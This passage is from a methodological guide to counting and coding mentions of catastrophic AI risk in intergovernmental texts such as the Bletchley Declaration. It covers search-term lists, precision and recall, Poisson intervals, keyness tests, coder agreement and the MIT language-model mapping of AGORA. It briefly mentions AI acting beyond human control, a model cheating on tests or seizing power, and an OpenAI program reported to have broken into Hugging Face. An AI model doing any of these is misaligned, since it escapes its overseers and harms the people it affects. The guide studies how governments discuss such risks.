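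Some search terms produce false hits because people also use them about other dangers. "Existential" often describes climate change, especially in speeches by small island states, or nuclear weapons, as in the Pact for the Future's sentence on nuclear war. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a research database for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". "Existential risk" brought in unrelated work, including articles about risks to people with an illness. "Global catastrophic risk" brought in less of it because few people outside the field use the phrase. Jehn and colleagues grouped the 3,437 results by shared references and discarded eight groups as irrelevant, then three smaller ones, but some false positives remained.

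"Catastrophic" has a similar problem with natural disasters. A sentence about AI helping to forecast catastrophic floods produces a core-list hit, even though it presents AI as protection. The Seoul statement similarly says that AI can help ensure safety from "disasters and accidents", so adding "disaster" to the list would count that hopeful sentence as a warning.

True and false hits can appear in adjacent sentences. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists which says that cooperation in the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The next sentence calls for cooperation against a catastrophe that could come from "unprecedented technology", meaning AI. The stem catastroph\* matches both sentences, but only the second is about AI. Because that sentence doesn't name AI, a program that required "AI" in the same sentence as the hit would wrongly reject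 it.

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons often speak of "human control" over the use of force, and "loss of human control" in such a passage is a core-list hit. But the worry may be that commanders will deliberately let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it works exactly as intended. António Guterres's demand that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines", which Borenstein reports, is about that kind of choice. A weapon that kept attacking after its operators tried to stop it, by contrast, would fit the UN panel's definition of lost control. The analyst needs a written rule for these cases, because the wording alone isn't enough to classify them.

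A speaker may also mention a risk only to deny it. Trump's line about people who say that "AI is going to kill us all" contains no core-list term, but if he had said "extinction" instead, a search using the core list would have counted his joke about the danger as a warning. An analyst measuring how often catastrophic risk from AI comes up could keep denials, since they are on that subject, but one measuring concern has to exclude them or count them separately.

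People who report someone else's view may agree with it. Trump attributed the fear to other people to mock it. Don Beyer, a member of the US Congress whom Wasil and Durgin quote, also attributed it to other people, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, but said "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". A rule that discarded all reported views would exclude Beyer's warning along with Trump's ridicule. For chair's summaries, the analyst should record whose view it was.

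### Finding the passages about AI in the first place

Before counting risk terms in long communiqués and General Assembly speeches, analysts usually have to find the parts about AI. "Artificial intelligence" is a poor search term for this, even when documents don't use another name for the technology, because some, such as the Seoul statement and the Hiroshima code, only use "AI". Searching for the abbreviation solves this, as long as the program looks for a whole word in capital letters.

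Trump's renaming of AI as "super intelligence" also complicates the list. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he chose the name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He said that US documents would use the new name and hoped that other countries' documents would too. Stan found no official White House transcript that day, and news outlets published versions that did not fully match. Borenstein's report uses both "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" when quoting the speech, so a search needs both spellings.

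Both "superintelligence" and "super intelligence" belong in the search for AI passages but not on the list of risk terms. In AI safety, "superintelligence" already meant a system far more capable than any human. If American officials follow the new, broader usage, a document about "super intelligence" in schools might be about ordinary chatbots, and it would be a mistake to count it as a text on superhuman AI.

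Missing the renamed documents could also bias the result. King and colleagues point out that people often change their words for political reasons, as when American supporters of "gay marriage" began to call it "marriage equality". A search for the old phrase would then lose supporters faster than opponents. Similarly, governments that adopt Trump's name for AI may be more likely to share his dislike of global controls. Searching only for "artificial intelligence" would miss some of them and make governments as a whole look more worried than they are.

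The shares of passages found at the two stages multiply. If the first search finds 80% of the passages on catastrophic AI risk and the term list matches half of those, the analyst ends up with 40% of all the relevant passages.

### Chinese and French equivalents

Translating the core list word for word creates false hits that the English list doesn't have.

| English entry | Simplified Chinese | French | What can go wrong |
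|---|---|---|---|
| extinct\* | 灭绝 | extinction | 灭绝 is also part of the Chinese for "genocide"; French *extinction* can mean switching a machine off |
| existential | 生存风险, 生存威胁 | existentiel\* | The similar-looking 存在风险 usually just means "there are risks" |
| catastroph\* | 灾难性 | catastroph\* | *Catastrophe* is the normal French word for a disaster |
| "loss of control" | 失控, 失去控制 | "perte de contrôle", "perte du contrôle" | 失控 also describes runaway prices or epidemics; the French phrase also describes a driver losing control of a car |

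The French stem catastroph\* may be the worst of these, although it looks the safest. The French for "disaster risk reduction", a standard term in UN documents, is *réduction des risques de catastrophe*. A French text on using AI to prepare for floods could therefore have several core-list hits where the English version has none. The Chinese word for "genocide" causes similar false hits in human rights documents. The abbreviation for AI is *IA* in French, and a case-insensitive search for "AI" may match the verb in *j'ai* ("I have").

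Each language's list needs its own test, because a higher total in French than in English may result from the lists themselves rather than from differences between the two groups of governments or the translators' choices.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a list of search terms works. Precision is the share of hits that refer to catastrophic risk from AI. Recall is the share of all passages about such risk that the list finds.

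precision = valid hits ÷ all hits

recall = relevant passages found ÷ all relevant passages

*Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis*, a 2006 article on news coverage of cancer, proposed judging search phrases by these two measures. Improving one often worsens the other. A wider search finds more of what exists but also brings in more irrelevant results, as the University of Newcastle's *Develop a search strategy* explains. Medical reviewers accept the extra irrelevant results because a person then checks what the search found, but an analyst who publishes raw totals has no such check.

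*Noise Pollution*, a study of search terms in automated text analysis, reviewed 105 articles from communication science, political science and sociology. About 73% of the articles gave their search terms, but only 12.4% reported any measure of how well the terms worked.

Precision is easier to estimate, because the analyst only has to read a random sample of hits. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched the annual reports of American companies for terms such as "machine learning" and got over 110,000 matches. They read 385 and found only two that were not about AI. But those terms, unlike "existential", have few other meanings. At the other extreme, *Noise Pollution* cites an earlier study in which searching for country names to find news about those countries gave 91% false positives.

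Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not estimate recall, which takes more work because someone has to look for missed passages in text that the search did not select. An easier method is to collect passages already known to be relevant, for example from commentaries, and see how many the list finds. This will probably overstate recall, since commentators like to quote vivid words such as "extinction".

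With both numbers, the analyst can correct a total. Multiplying hits by precision removes the false ones, and dividing by recall allows for the passages that the list missed:

true passages = hits × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a list of search terms returns 40 hits, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. Then 40 × 0.6 = 24 of the hits are relevant. Since the list finds only half of the relevant passages, the documents should contain 24 ÷ 0.5 = 48 in total.

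The formula assumes one valid hit per passage, so the analyst should merge hits from the same passage before applying it. For example, paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement is one passage with three broad-list hits. The formula also can't correct a count of zero. The core list has no hits in the Seoul statement, so the formula gives an estimate of zero.

The estimate of 48 passages also depends on how accurate the recall figure is. If the recall of 0.5 came from a hand-read sample in which the search found five of ten relevant passages, finding six would have lowered the estimate to 40, and finding four would have raised it to 60.

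Some researchers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean. It is useful for choosing between lists but not for correcting totals. A list with precision of 0.5 and recall of 0.6 has the same F1 score as the list in the example, but it would return about 58 hits from the same 48 passages, where the example list returned 40.

### When the vocabulary changes

An imperfect list can still show a trend correctly if its precision and recall stay the same from year to year. Changes in drafters' wording can distort the trend. In this invented example, both years have the same number of real passages, but more of those in the second year use phrases that are not on the list.

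| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real passages on catastrophic AI risk | 50 | 50 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Valid hits | 40 | 20 |
| Valid hits ÷ recall | 50 | 50 |

Without the correction, attention to catastrophic risk seems to have halved. Checking precision would not reveal the mistake, because all the hits in the table are valid in both years.

For example, in the roughly six months between the Bletchley and Seoul texts, core-list hits fell from one to zero, while the additional hits from the broad list rose from two to three. Seoul's ministers still discussed the danger, but they wrote "severe" where Bletchley had "catastrophic", and described loss of control in more detail without using that name. Somebody may have chosen the milder adjective on purpose, and a researcher interested in that choice should study the uncorrected words. But in a measure of how much governments wrote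 about the danger, the change of wording causes an error that needs correcting.

Using the broad list for every year only partly solves the problem, because its additions come largely from texts written in 2023 and 2024. The list may miss terms drafters used for the same dangers in 2019, and it may already miss newer ones. For instance, Borenstein called the OpenAI program that broke into Hugging Face "rogue", a word on neither list. The analyst should therefore estimate recall separately for each period by reading documents from that period in full.

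## From counts to rates: length, zeros and chance

Comparing term counts across documents is harder than producing them, which a program can do in seconds. One text may be two pages long and another 200. The core terms are also rare, so many comparisons are between very small numbers, such as one hit and none. The Bletchley Declaration is a good example because it has a single core-list hit, the word "catastrophic".

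### Hits, rates, documents and paragraphs

The raw number of hits is enough to tell whether drafters used a term at all. Comparing documents of different lengths requires a rate:

rate = hits ÷ words × 1,000

In the UK Government's text, the declaration has 1,135 words, excluding the title, the list of countries and the notes at the end. Its rate is 1 ÷ 1,135 × 1,000, or about 0.88 hits per 1,000 words. Including the list and the notes raises the length to 1,217 words and lowers the rate to 0.82. Hyphens matter less here, since splitting the declaration's eight hyphenated words, such as "human-centric", raises the count only to 1,143. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, warn that such details can change results a great deal and that researchers often overlook them. It is safest to apply one rule to every document and to check that the search finds both "self-replicating" and "self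 replicating".

Rates are unstable in short texts. One hit in a 200-word statement gives a rate of 5 per 1,000 words, almost six times the Bletchley Declaration's. Rates also depend on how much of the document covers other topics. If governments had added another 1,135 words on trade to the declaration, its rate would have halved without any change to the warning.

Document prevalence is the share of documents with at least one valid hit. Repetition doesn't affect it, so a report that uses "existential" 80 times counts once. But a short text counts as much as a long one, a drawback that *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) also notes about word lists built this way. If hits occurred at random at Bletchley's rate, a 300-word statement would have a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a 10,000-word report would have a chance above 99.9%. A body's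 prevalence will therefore rise if it starts to publish longer documents, even if it writes about AI exactly as before.

The share of paragraphs with a valid hit is less sensitive to length and repetition. The declaration has ten paragraphs if its two bullet points count as part of the paragraph that introduces them. One contains a core-list term and two contain a broad-list term, so the shares are 10% and 20%. Counting the bullet points separately lowers them to 8% and 17%. Paragraphs also differ in length, from 57 to 184 words in the declaration, and a General Assembly resolution with dozens of one-sentence paragraphs is hard to compare with a declaration with long paragraphs.

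For G7 texts, an analyst could instead use the commitment, which is Kirton's unit. The share of commitments that concern catastrophic risk indicates how much governments promised to do about it, but not how often they warned of it.

### When one long report dominates

An analyst can calculate a single rate for several documents by pooling them, which means dividing total hits by total words, or by averaging the rates of the individual documents. The two methods can give very different rates. In this invented example, a corpus has nine declarations of 1,000 words each and one expert report of 91,000 words. In the second year, the declarations stop using the terms.

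| Invented example | Words each year | Hits, year 1 | Hits, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine declarations | 9,000 | 9 | 0 |
| One expert report | 91,000 | 182 | 182 |
| **Pooled rate** | | **1.91** | **1.82** |
| **Average of the ten rates** | | **1.10** | **0.20** |

The pooled rate falls by only 5% because the report supplies 91% of the words, while the average falls by 82%. The average is a much better measure here of what governments agreed to write, though a separate series for the declarations would be better still. But averaging gives a 200-word statement the same weight as the report, so one hit in the statement moves the result a lot.

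Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, found an extreme case in a collection of British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 56.7 times per million words and female authors 20.2 times. However, all 408 of the men's uses came from one of their 203 texts, while the women's 169 uses came from four of their 206. The men's pooled rate is almost three times the women's, but the name's prevalence, the share of texts containing it, is higher among the women's texts.

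### What chance can do to a single hit

The drafters at Bletchley might easily have written "very serious" instead of "serious, even catastrophic", and the core-list count would have been zero. The simplest way to allow for accidents of this kind is the Poisson model, in which every word has the same tiny chance of being a hit, regardless of the words around it. If texts of a given length contain μ hits on average, the probability that one of them contains exactly k is:

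P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

For zero hits, this reduces to e^(−μ). Suppose a later declaration is 1,000 words long and its drafters are as inclined to use core-list terms as Bletchley's were. Then μ is 0.88, and the chance of finding no hits is e^(−0.88), or 41%. The disappearance of "catastrophic" from the later text would therefore be weak evidence that governments had lost interest.

The same model gives a range of averages that are compatible with an observed count. The exact 95% interval is:

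lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here χ²(p; n) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom falls with probability p. Spreadsheets calculate it with a function usually named CHISQ.INV. For a count of zero, the lower limit is zero.

| Hits found | 95% interval for the average number | As a rate in a text of 1,135 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 3.25 |
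| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.02 to 4.91 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 1.43 to 10.28 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 4.22 to 16.20 |

The first row means that even if such texts averaged 3.69 hits, one in forty would have none. Some researchers use 3 instead of 3.69 because they allow a 5% chance of error at the upper end and none at the lower. The row for one hit is hardly more informative. Bletchley's single "catastrophic" is compatible with any underlying rate from 0.02 to 4.91 per 1,000 words, a roughly 220-fold range.

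A longer text without a hit is better evidence of a real fall. At a rate of 0.88 per 1,000 words, the chance of finding nothing drops to 5% at about 3,400 words, since e^(−3) is roughly 0.05 and 3 × 1,135 is roughly 3,400. But this calculation treats 0.88 as the true rate, when the only evidence for it is one word in one document.

If two texts have the same underlying rate and contain one hit between them, the hit is equally likely to be at any word position in either. The probability that it falls in the first text is therefore that text's share of their combined word count.

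| Length of a later text with no hit | Chance of this if the true rate is exactly 0.88 | Chance that the only hit falls in Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 64% | 69% |
| 1,000 words | 41% | 53% |
| 2,000 words | 17% | 36% |
| 3,400 words | 5% | 25% |
| 21,600 words | Almost zero | 5% |

By the stricter standard, the later text would have to be about 21,600 words long, 19 times the length of the declaration. Few negotiated texts on AI are close to that long. Even that length may not be enough to show a decline if the analyst chose Bletchley as the starting point because it contains the word. A text picked for containing a rare term will usually use it at a higher rate than its drafters normally do, so the next text is likely to look like a decline even if their usage hasn't changed.

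### Words that come in clusters

The Poisson calculations rely on a false assumption, that drafters choose each word without regard to the rest of the document. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, compared two words that each appeared about 1,000 times in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Somewhat" appeared in 979 stories, close to the 1,007 or so expected under the Poisson model, but "boycott" appeared in only 676, when about 1,003 were expected. People can use "somewhat" in a story about anything, but a journalist who writes "boycott" once is probably writing about a boycott and will need the word again.

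In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church measured this effect by splitting news stories in half. In Associated Press stories from 1990, "hostages" appeared in the second half of 1.5% of all stories, but in the second half of 56% of the stories that had the word in the first half. Church also found that a word's overall frequency strongly affects whether it appears in a document but has almost no effect on whether it then appears again.

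"Extinction" and "catastrophic" surely cluster in certain documents, more like "boycott" than like "somewhat". At the same overall rate, clustered words leave more documents with no hits, so a zero is even weaker evidence than it would be under the Poisson model. A single phrase can also produce two hits, as "catastrophic and existential risks" does in the Pact for the Future.

Drafters of diplomatic texts often repeat stock phrases. The word "fora" appears six times in the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" and twice in slight variations of it. Anyone who treated these as six independent choices would badly overestimate how much they could learn from the count.

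The problem is bigger when drafters copy agreed language from one document to the next. Suppose governments accept a sentence containing "catastrophic" in one resolution and repeat it word for word in the next four. The analyst finds five hits, with a Poisson interval of 1.62 to 11.67. But governments may have argued over the sentence only once, and the interval for one hit starts at 0.025. In that case, counting the copies as independent makes the lower limit 64 times too high. Copying also affects zeros. If most of a new resolution repeats an older one that had no risk terms, its lack of hits largely repeats the old result, and the copied paragraphs should not count towards the 3,400 or 21,600 words.

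### Better ways to allow for clustering

One option is a model in which the rate varies between documents. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Federalist Papers, describes the most common one, the negative binomial. It has a second parameter, κ, which controls how much the rate varies:

variance = μ + μ² ÷ κ

chance of no hit = (1 + μ ÷ κ)^(−κ)

When κ is very large, the results are the same as in the Poisson model. When it is small, a few documents have many hits and most have none. With μ at 0.88 and κ at 0.5, a value invented for illustration, the chance that a 1,000-word text has no hit rises from 41% to 60%. It would take six separately drafted texts of that length, all without a hit, to bring the chance below 5%, compared with four under the Poisson model. When hits cluster like this, the number of documents matters more than the number of words. A single text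 with no hits would need to be about 226,000 words long to reach the same threshold, because it might just be about something else.

There is good evidence that models of this type describe real writing better. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) fitted a related model to 80% of a collection of texts and tested it on the rest. On newswire stories and on online discussions, it predicted the unseen texts better than a model that treats words as independent. Another version, the beta-binomial, suits a term count especially well because it divides each document into one target term and all its other words, as *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) explains. However, it is difficult to estimate how much the rate varies. A dozen G7 statements with three hits in total give almost no information about κ, so it is better to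 show results for several values than to present one as established.

Resampling whole documents, or bootstrapping, estimates the variation without a formula. Suppose the corpus has ten declarations. The program picks ten at random, putting each one back before the next pick, so some declarations appear twice and others not at all. It calculates the rate for this sample, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If only one of the ten declarations has any hits, about 35% of the samples will leave it out, and the interval will correctly extend down to zero. But if none of the ten has a hit, every sample gives a rate of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. This interval wrongly suggests certainty where data are lacking, so for an all-zero corpus the Poisson upper limit is more informative, even though it is probably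 too low.

Copied sentences need a separate correction, because resampling also treats the documents as independent. The simplest correction is to count each sentence once, in the text where it first appeared, and to publish that series beside the full one. The full series is still useful for seeing what each group of governments has formally endorsed.

### Keyness: comparing two sets of documents

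Linguists use "keyness" for how strongly a word's frequency in one corpus differs from its frequency in another. The most common measure is the log-likelihood score. If a term has a hits in a corpus of c words and b hits in a corpus of d words, the first step is to calculate how many hits each corpus would have if the rates were equal:

E₁ = c × (a + b) ÷ (c + d)

E₂ = d × (a + b) ÷ (c + d)

The score is then:

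LL = 2 × [a × ln(a ÷ E₁) + b × ln(b ÷ E₂)]

If either count is zero, its part of the sum is zero. A score above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level and one above 6.63 at the 1% level. Rayson and Potts stress that a lower score means only that there is too little evidence to say the rates differ, not that they are equal.

The score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so with enough text even a tiny difference can score highly. *Log Ratio*, an introduction from CASS, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, therefore recommends measuring the size of the difference, using the base-2 logarithm of one rate divided by the other. A log ratio of 1 means the first rate is double the second, and 2 means it is four times as high. All the rows in this table are invented except for Bletchley's hit count and word count.

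| Comparison | First corpus | Second corpus | LL | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and a later text | 1 hit in 1,135 words | 0 in 1,000 | 1.26 | Undefined |
| Two small corpora | 12 in 20,000 | 3 in 20,000 | 5.78 | 2.00 |
| Ten times as much text | 120 in 200,000 | 30 in 200,000 | 57.8 | 2.00 |
| Very large corpora | 1,200 in 2 million | 1,000 in 2 million | 18.2 | 0.26 |

For Bletchley, E₁ is 1,135 × 1 ÷ 2,135, or 0.53, and 2 × ln(1 ÷ 0.53) is about 1.26, well below 3.84. The last row scores much higher than the second, although its difference is only 20%.

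Log-likelihood has the same weakness as the Poisson model. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) points out that the usual tests treat a corpus as a random sample of individual words, although researchers collect whole texts. In the "Matilda" case, log-likelihood gave a p-value below 0.0001, apparently very strong evidence that male and female authors differ. Resampling whole texts gave a p-value of 0.78, which is no evidence of a difference.

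*Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) showed that this happens even when there is no real difference. Kilgarriff randomly split 820 British texts into two halves and compared them with a chi-squared test, which makes the same assumption. The test reported a significant difference for many words, including most of the common ones. Lijffijt and colleagues ran a similar exercise 500 times for 3,302 words and checked whether each test gave false alarms as often as it should. Log-likelihood failed this check for 65% of the words, and resampling whole texts failed for 3.6%.

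Those words each occurred at least 50 times. For words that occurred 20 to 50 times, log-likelihood almost always failed. Resampling did best, but it was less reliable than it was for the more frequent words. Core-list terms in negotiated AI texts may well occur fewer than 20 times in total, so no test is likely to be very informative about them.

For small sets of documents, a permutation test is easier to understand. Suppose four of five earlier declarations contain a core-list term and none of five later ones does. If the date made no difference, any four of the ten would be equally likely to be the ones with a term. There are 210 ways to choose four from ten, and in only five of them are all four in the earlier group, a probability of 2.4%. Including the equally uneven result in the other direction makes it 4.8%. If only three of the earlier declarations contained a term, the two-way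 figure would be 16.7%. This test avoids the problem of clustering within documents, but shared wording between documents still makes its probabilities too low.

### When the corpus is complete

If an analyst reads 50 of 300 OECD reports chosen at random, a sampling interval has a straightforward meaning, because another 50 would have given a different result. If the analyst has every G7 leaders' statement on AI from a given period, there are no unread statements to make inferences about, and the rate is exact apart from mistakes in collecting, counting or classifying. Likewise, the Bletchley Declaration's single use of "catastrophic" needs no interval.

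*A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* (Koplenig, 2019) argues that the complete works of Jane Austen and Shakespeare are not random samples. One reviewer objected that an author's books could be a sample of all the books the author might have written. Koplenig replied that the unwritten books had no chance of being selected. He recommends a permutation test for judging whether a difference is too large to attribute to chance, without claiming anything about a wider population.

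The objection is right about sampling, but a Poisson interval can still be useful for a complete corpus if the analyst labels it as describing a hypothetical redrafting, in which the same governments have the same concerns but small details of wording differ by chance. The interval of 0.02 to 4.91 for Bletchley doesn't cast doubt on the count of one, but it is a reason not to treat the difference between one and zero as a change in governments' underlying tendency to use the word. The interval doesn't cover errors from other sources, such as a term list with poor recall, which can easily matter more than chance.

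### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to recalculate every published figure. The right-hand column contains the checklist entries for Bletchley, or describes what to report when there are several documents.

| What to report | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Text and version | Bletchley Declaration, UK Government web page updated on 13 February 2025 |
| Length and counting rule | 1,135 words; hyphenated words count as one; title, country list and notes left out |
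| Terms, hits and valid hits | Core list; one hit, one valid |
| Rate | 0.88 per 1,000 words |
| Paragraphs with a valid hit | One of ten, counting bullet points with their introduction |
| Interval and what it means | 0.02 to 4.91 per 1,000 words; Poisson model of chance in wording, not sampling error; too narrow if words cluster |
| Pooled and average rates | For several documents, give both, with the number of documents and total words |
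| Document prevalence | Give the numbers as well as the percentage, such as "2 of 9" |
| Largest contributor | Name the document with the most hits and give the pooled rate without it |
| Copied wording | Give totals with and without repeated sentences |
| Zeros | List the documents with no hits and the length of each |
| Comparisons | Give the size of the difference as well as any test result, and say whether the test treats words or whole documents as independent |

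## Coding passages by meaning

In coding, a person or a language model reads each passage and assigns it to categories defined in advance in a written guide, the codebook. This can show whether drafters warned of a danger, reported somebody else's warning or dismissed it, which a word search cannot show. The analyst can then count, for example, the passages in which governments themselves warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, whatever words they use.

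Ideally, coders read every paragraph on AI, not only the search hits. If there are too many paragraphs, they can read a random sample.

### A short codebook

A codebook needs to explain its categories as well as name them. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe a good model in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its codebook has 77 codes. Most have a detailed definition, and the more complex ones also have sample text and keywords that may indicate the code applies. The codebook also separates a property of an AI system, such as bias, from the harm that may follow, such as injury or financial loss.

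Passages about extreme risk need fewer codes. The table applies five questions to an invented sentence: "Ministers noted the view of some experts that AI systems acting beyond human control could have catastrophic consequences, and agreed to share research on preventing this."

| Question | Possible codes | Rule | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risk does the passage name? | Loss of control; misuse for mass harm; other; unspecified | Code the danger described, even if no listed term appears | Loss of control |
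| How severe is it? | Extinction or permanent collapse; catastrophe; lesser harm; not stated | Go by the text's own words, not by how bad the coder thinks the risk is | Catastrophe |
| What causes it? | AI acting against people's intentions; people using AI; something other than AI; unclear | Read the neighbouring sentences too | AI acting against people's intentions |
| Does the text endorse the claim? | Asserts; hedges; reports without taking a position; rejects | "Could" is enough for "asserts"; "hedges" requires some further doubt | Reports |
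| What action is attached? | None; general aim; specific measure | Count only action against this risk | General aim |

The core list matches one term here, "catastrophic". Without the phrase "the view of some experts", the count would be the same, but the ministers would be asserting the danger themselves.

Endorsement is probably the hardest question for coders to agree on. If ministers agree to share research on preventing a catastrophe, one coder might argue that they must believe the danger is real, and another that they settled on research because they couldn't agree on the danger. Under the codebook, coders therefore record the action separately and judge endorsement only from how the text presents the claim.

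AGORA's annotators consider only operative text, meaning provisions with practical effect, and disregard explanatory preambles. This rule is sensible for statutes but would not suit diplomatic texts, because UN resolutions often put their warnings in the preamble. A strict reading would also exclude the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about "catastrophic" harm, which describes a danger but doesn't require anyone to act.

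### Agreement between coders

If two people apply the same codebook to the same passages and often disagree, the resulting counts depend on who did the coding. The obvious check is the percentage of passages on which they agree, but two coders who rarely say yes will agree most of the time even if they choose their passages at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

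κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders read 1,000 passages and disagree on 20 when coding a rare category and on 20 when coding a common one.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 10 | 10 |
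| Only the second coder says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 970 | 490 |
| Observed agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 96.08% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

For the rare category, each coder says yes to 2% of passages. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of passages and both say no to 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, for a total chance agreement of 96.08%. Their observed agreement is 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49.

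The last row shows AC1, an alternative to kappa that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for cases like this. It has the same form but calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passages that the coders flag. For the rare category, chance agreement is only 3.92%, so AC1 is 0.98.

Both figures are correct, but kappa is the more useful warning for someone counting catastrophic-risk passages. The two coders both flagged only 10 of the 30 passages that either one flagged, and most of their agreement was on passages that neither flagged. It is safest to publish the four counts, so that anyone can calculate either measure.

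AGORA's test of agreement between its coders used AC1 because most of its codes apply to few documents. Two separate pairs, each with an annotator and a second person who checked the work, coded the same 21 documents. Arnold and colleagues report an average AC1 of 0.83, with individual codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. An average document carried about 10 of the 77 codes, or 13%. At that rate, two pairs assigning codes at random would agree on about 77% of their decisions, so raw percentage agreement would have been high almost regardless of how carefully the pairs worked.

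### The MIT mapping of AGORA

The largest attempt to code AI governance documents by risk uses a language model in place of human coders. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, had the model rate each of over 1,000 documents from AGORA against 24 kinds of risk. These are the subdomains in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that sorted risks from earlier publications into seven domains. They include "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

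Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give the scale:

| Score | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coverage | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2 | Minimal coverage | A brief mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific measures |
| 3 | Good coverage | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph |

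A single strong sentence, such as one stating that AI could cause human extinction, scores 2, the same as a passing mention of the risk, because higher scores depend on detail about what to do. A full paragraph of warning with no measures, like paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement taken alone, fits neither 2 nor 3 very well. For intergovernmental declarations, the more useful comparison is therefore between a score of 1 and anything higher.

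The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Six documents are too few to check the rarer risks. Only 5.6% of the American documents in the table below mention AI pursuing its own goals, so a random six would have about a 71% chance of containing no example. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a paper on press coverage, used a larger test of 300 randomly chosen reports of harm that people had sorted into the taxonomy's seven domains. For the governance documents, the team was still working on a systematic validation, and using spot checks in the meantime, when the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* presented results from a March 2026 snapshot.

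The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the topics covered by the most documents across the whole collection were security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The topics covered by the fewest were AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

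The high ranking of "governance failure" is doubtful. The category is meant to cover cases where rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI. An earlier page of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model did not apply the category accurately enough for the ranking to be used. The team also found that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text uses the language of governance, and intergovernmental documents on AI use it heavily.

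Hung and colleagues published figures for 684 US federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The figures below are for the subdomains closest to extreme risk, with the most and least covered subdomains included for comparison.

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | With good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
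| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The paper's figure of 112 for weapons may be wrong. An appendix prints the definition of the weapons subdomain beside "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the definition of fraud beside weapons. This may be only a layout mistake, which would not affect the figure. But if the model received the definitions in that order, the correct figure for weapons may be the 160 that the paper gives for fraud.

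None of these rows is a count of documents on catastrophic risk, because the taxonomy sorts risks by type and doesn't record severity. A bill about a model that cheats on its tests and one about a model that seizes power could both count as AI pursuing its own goals. The "Loss of human agency" row can't be read as a count of documents on loss of control, because it also covers people who hand over too many decisions to AI and feel disempowered. Adding the rows together wouldn't give a count of catastrophic-risk documents either, since one document can appear in several rows.

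The mapping is even less informative about the OECD, G7, G20 and UN. Neither MIT nor Georgetown gives a separate figure for intergovernmental documents in its descriptions of the collection. The number can't be large, because the 684 federal documents make up roughly two thirds of the total, and the rest must also cover American states, China, the European Union and companies. When AGORA launched in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully coded documents were US federal laws and regulations, or sections of them. *Documentation*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's guide to the dataset, explains that the Observatory's staff collect non-American documents ad hoc, so the intergovernmental documents wouldn't be a representative set even if they were counted exactly. The dataset does list the authority that issued each document, so an analyst can pick out the intergovernmental ones and recode them.

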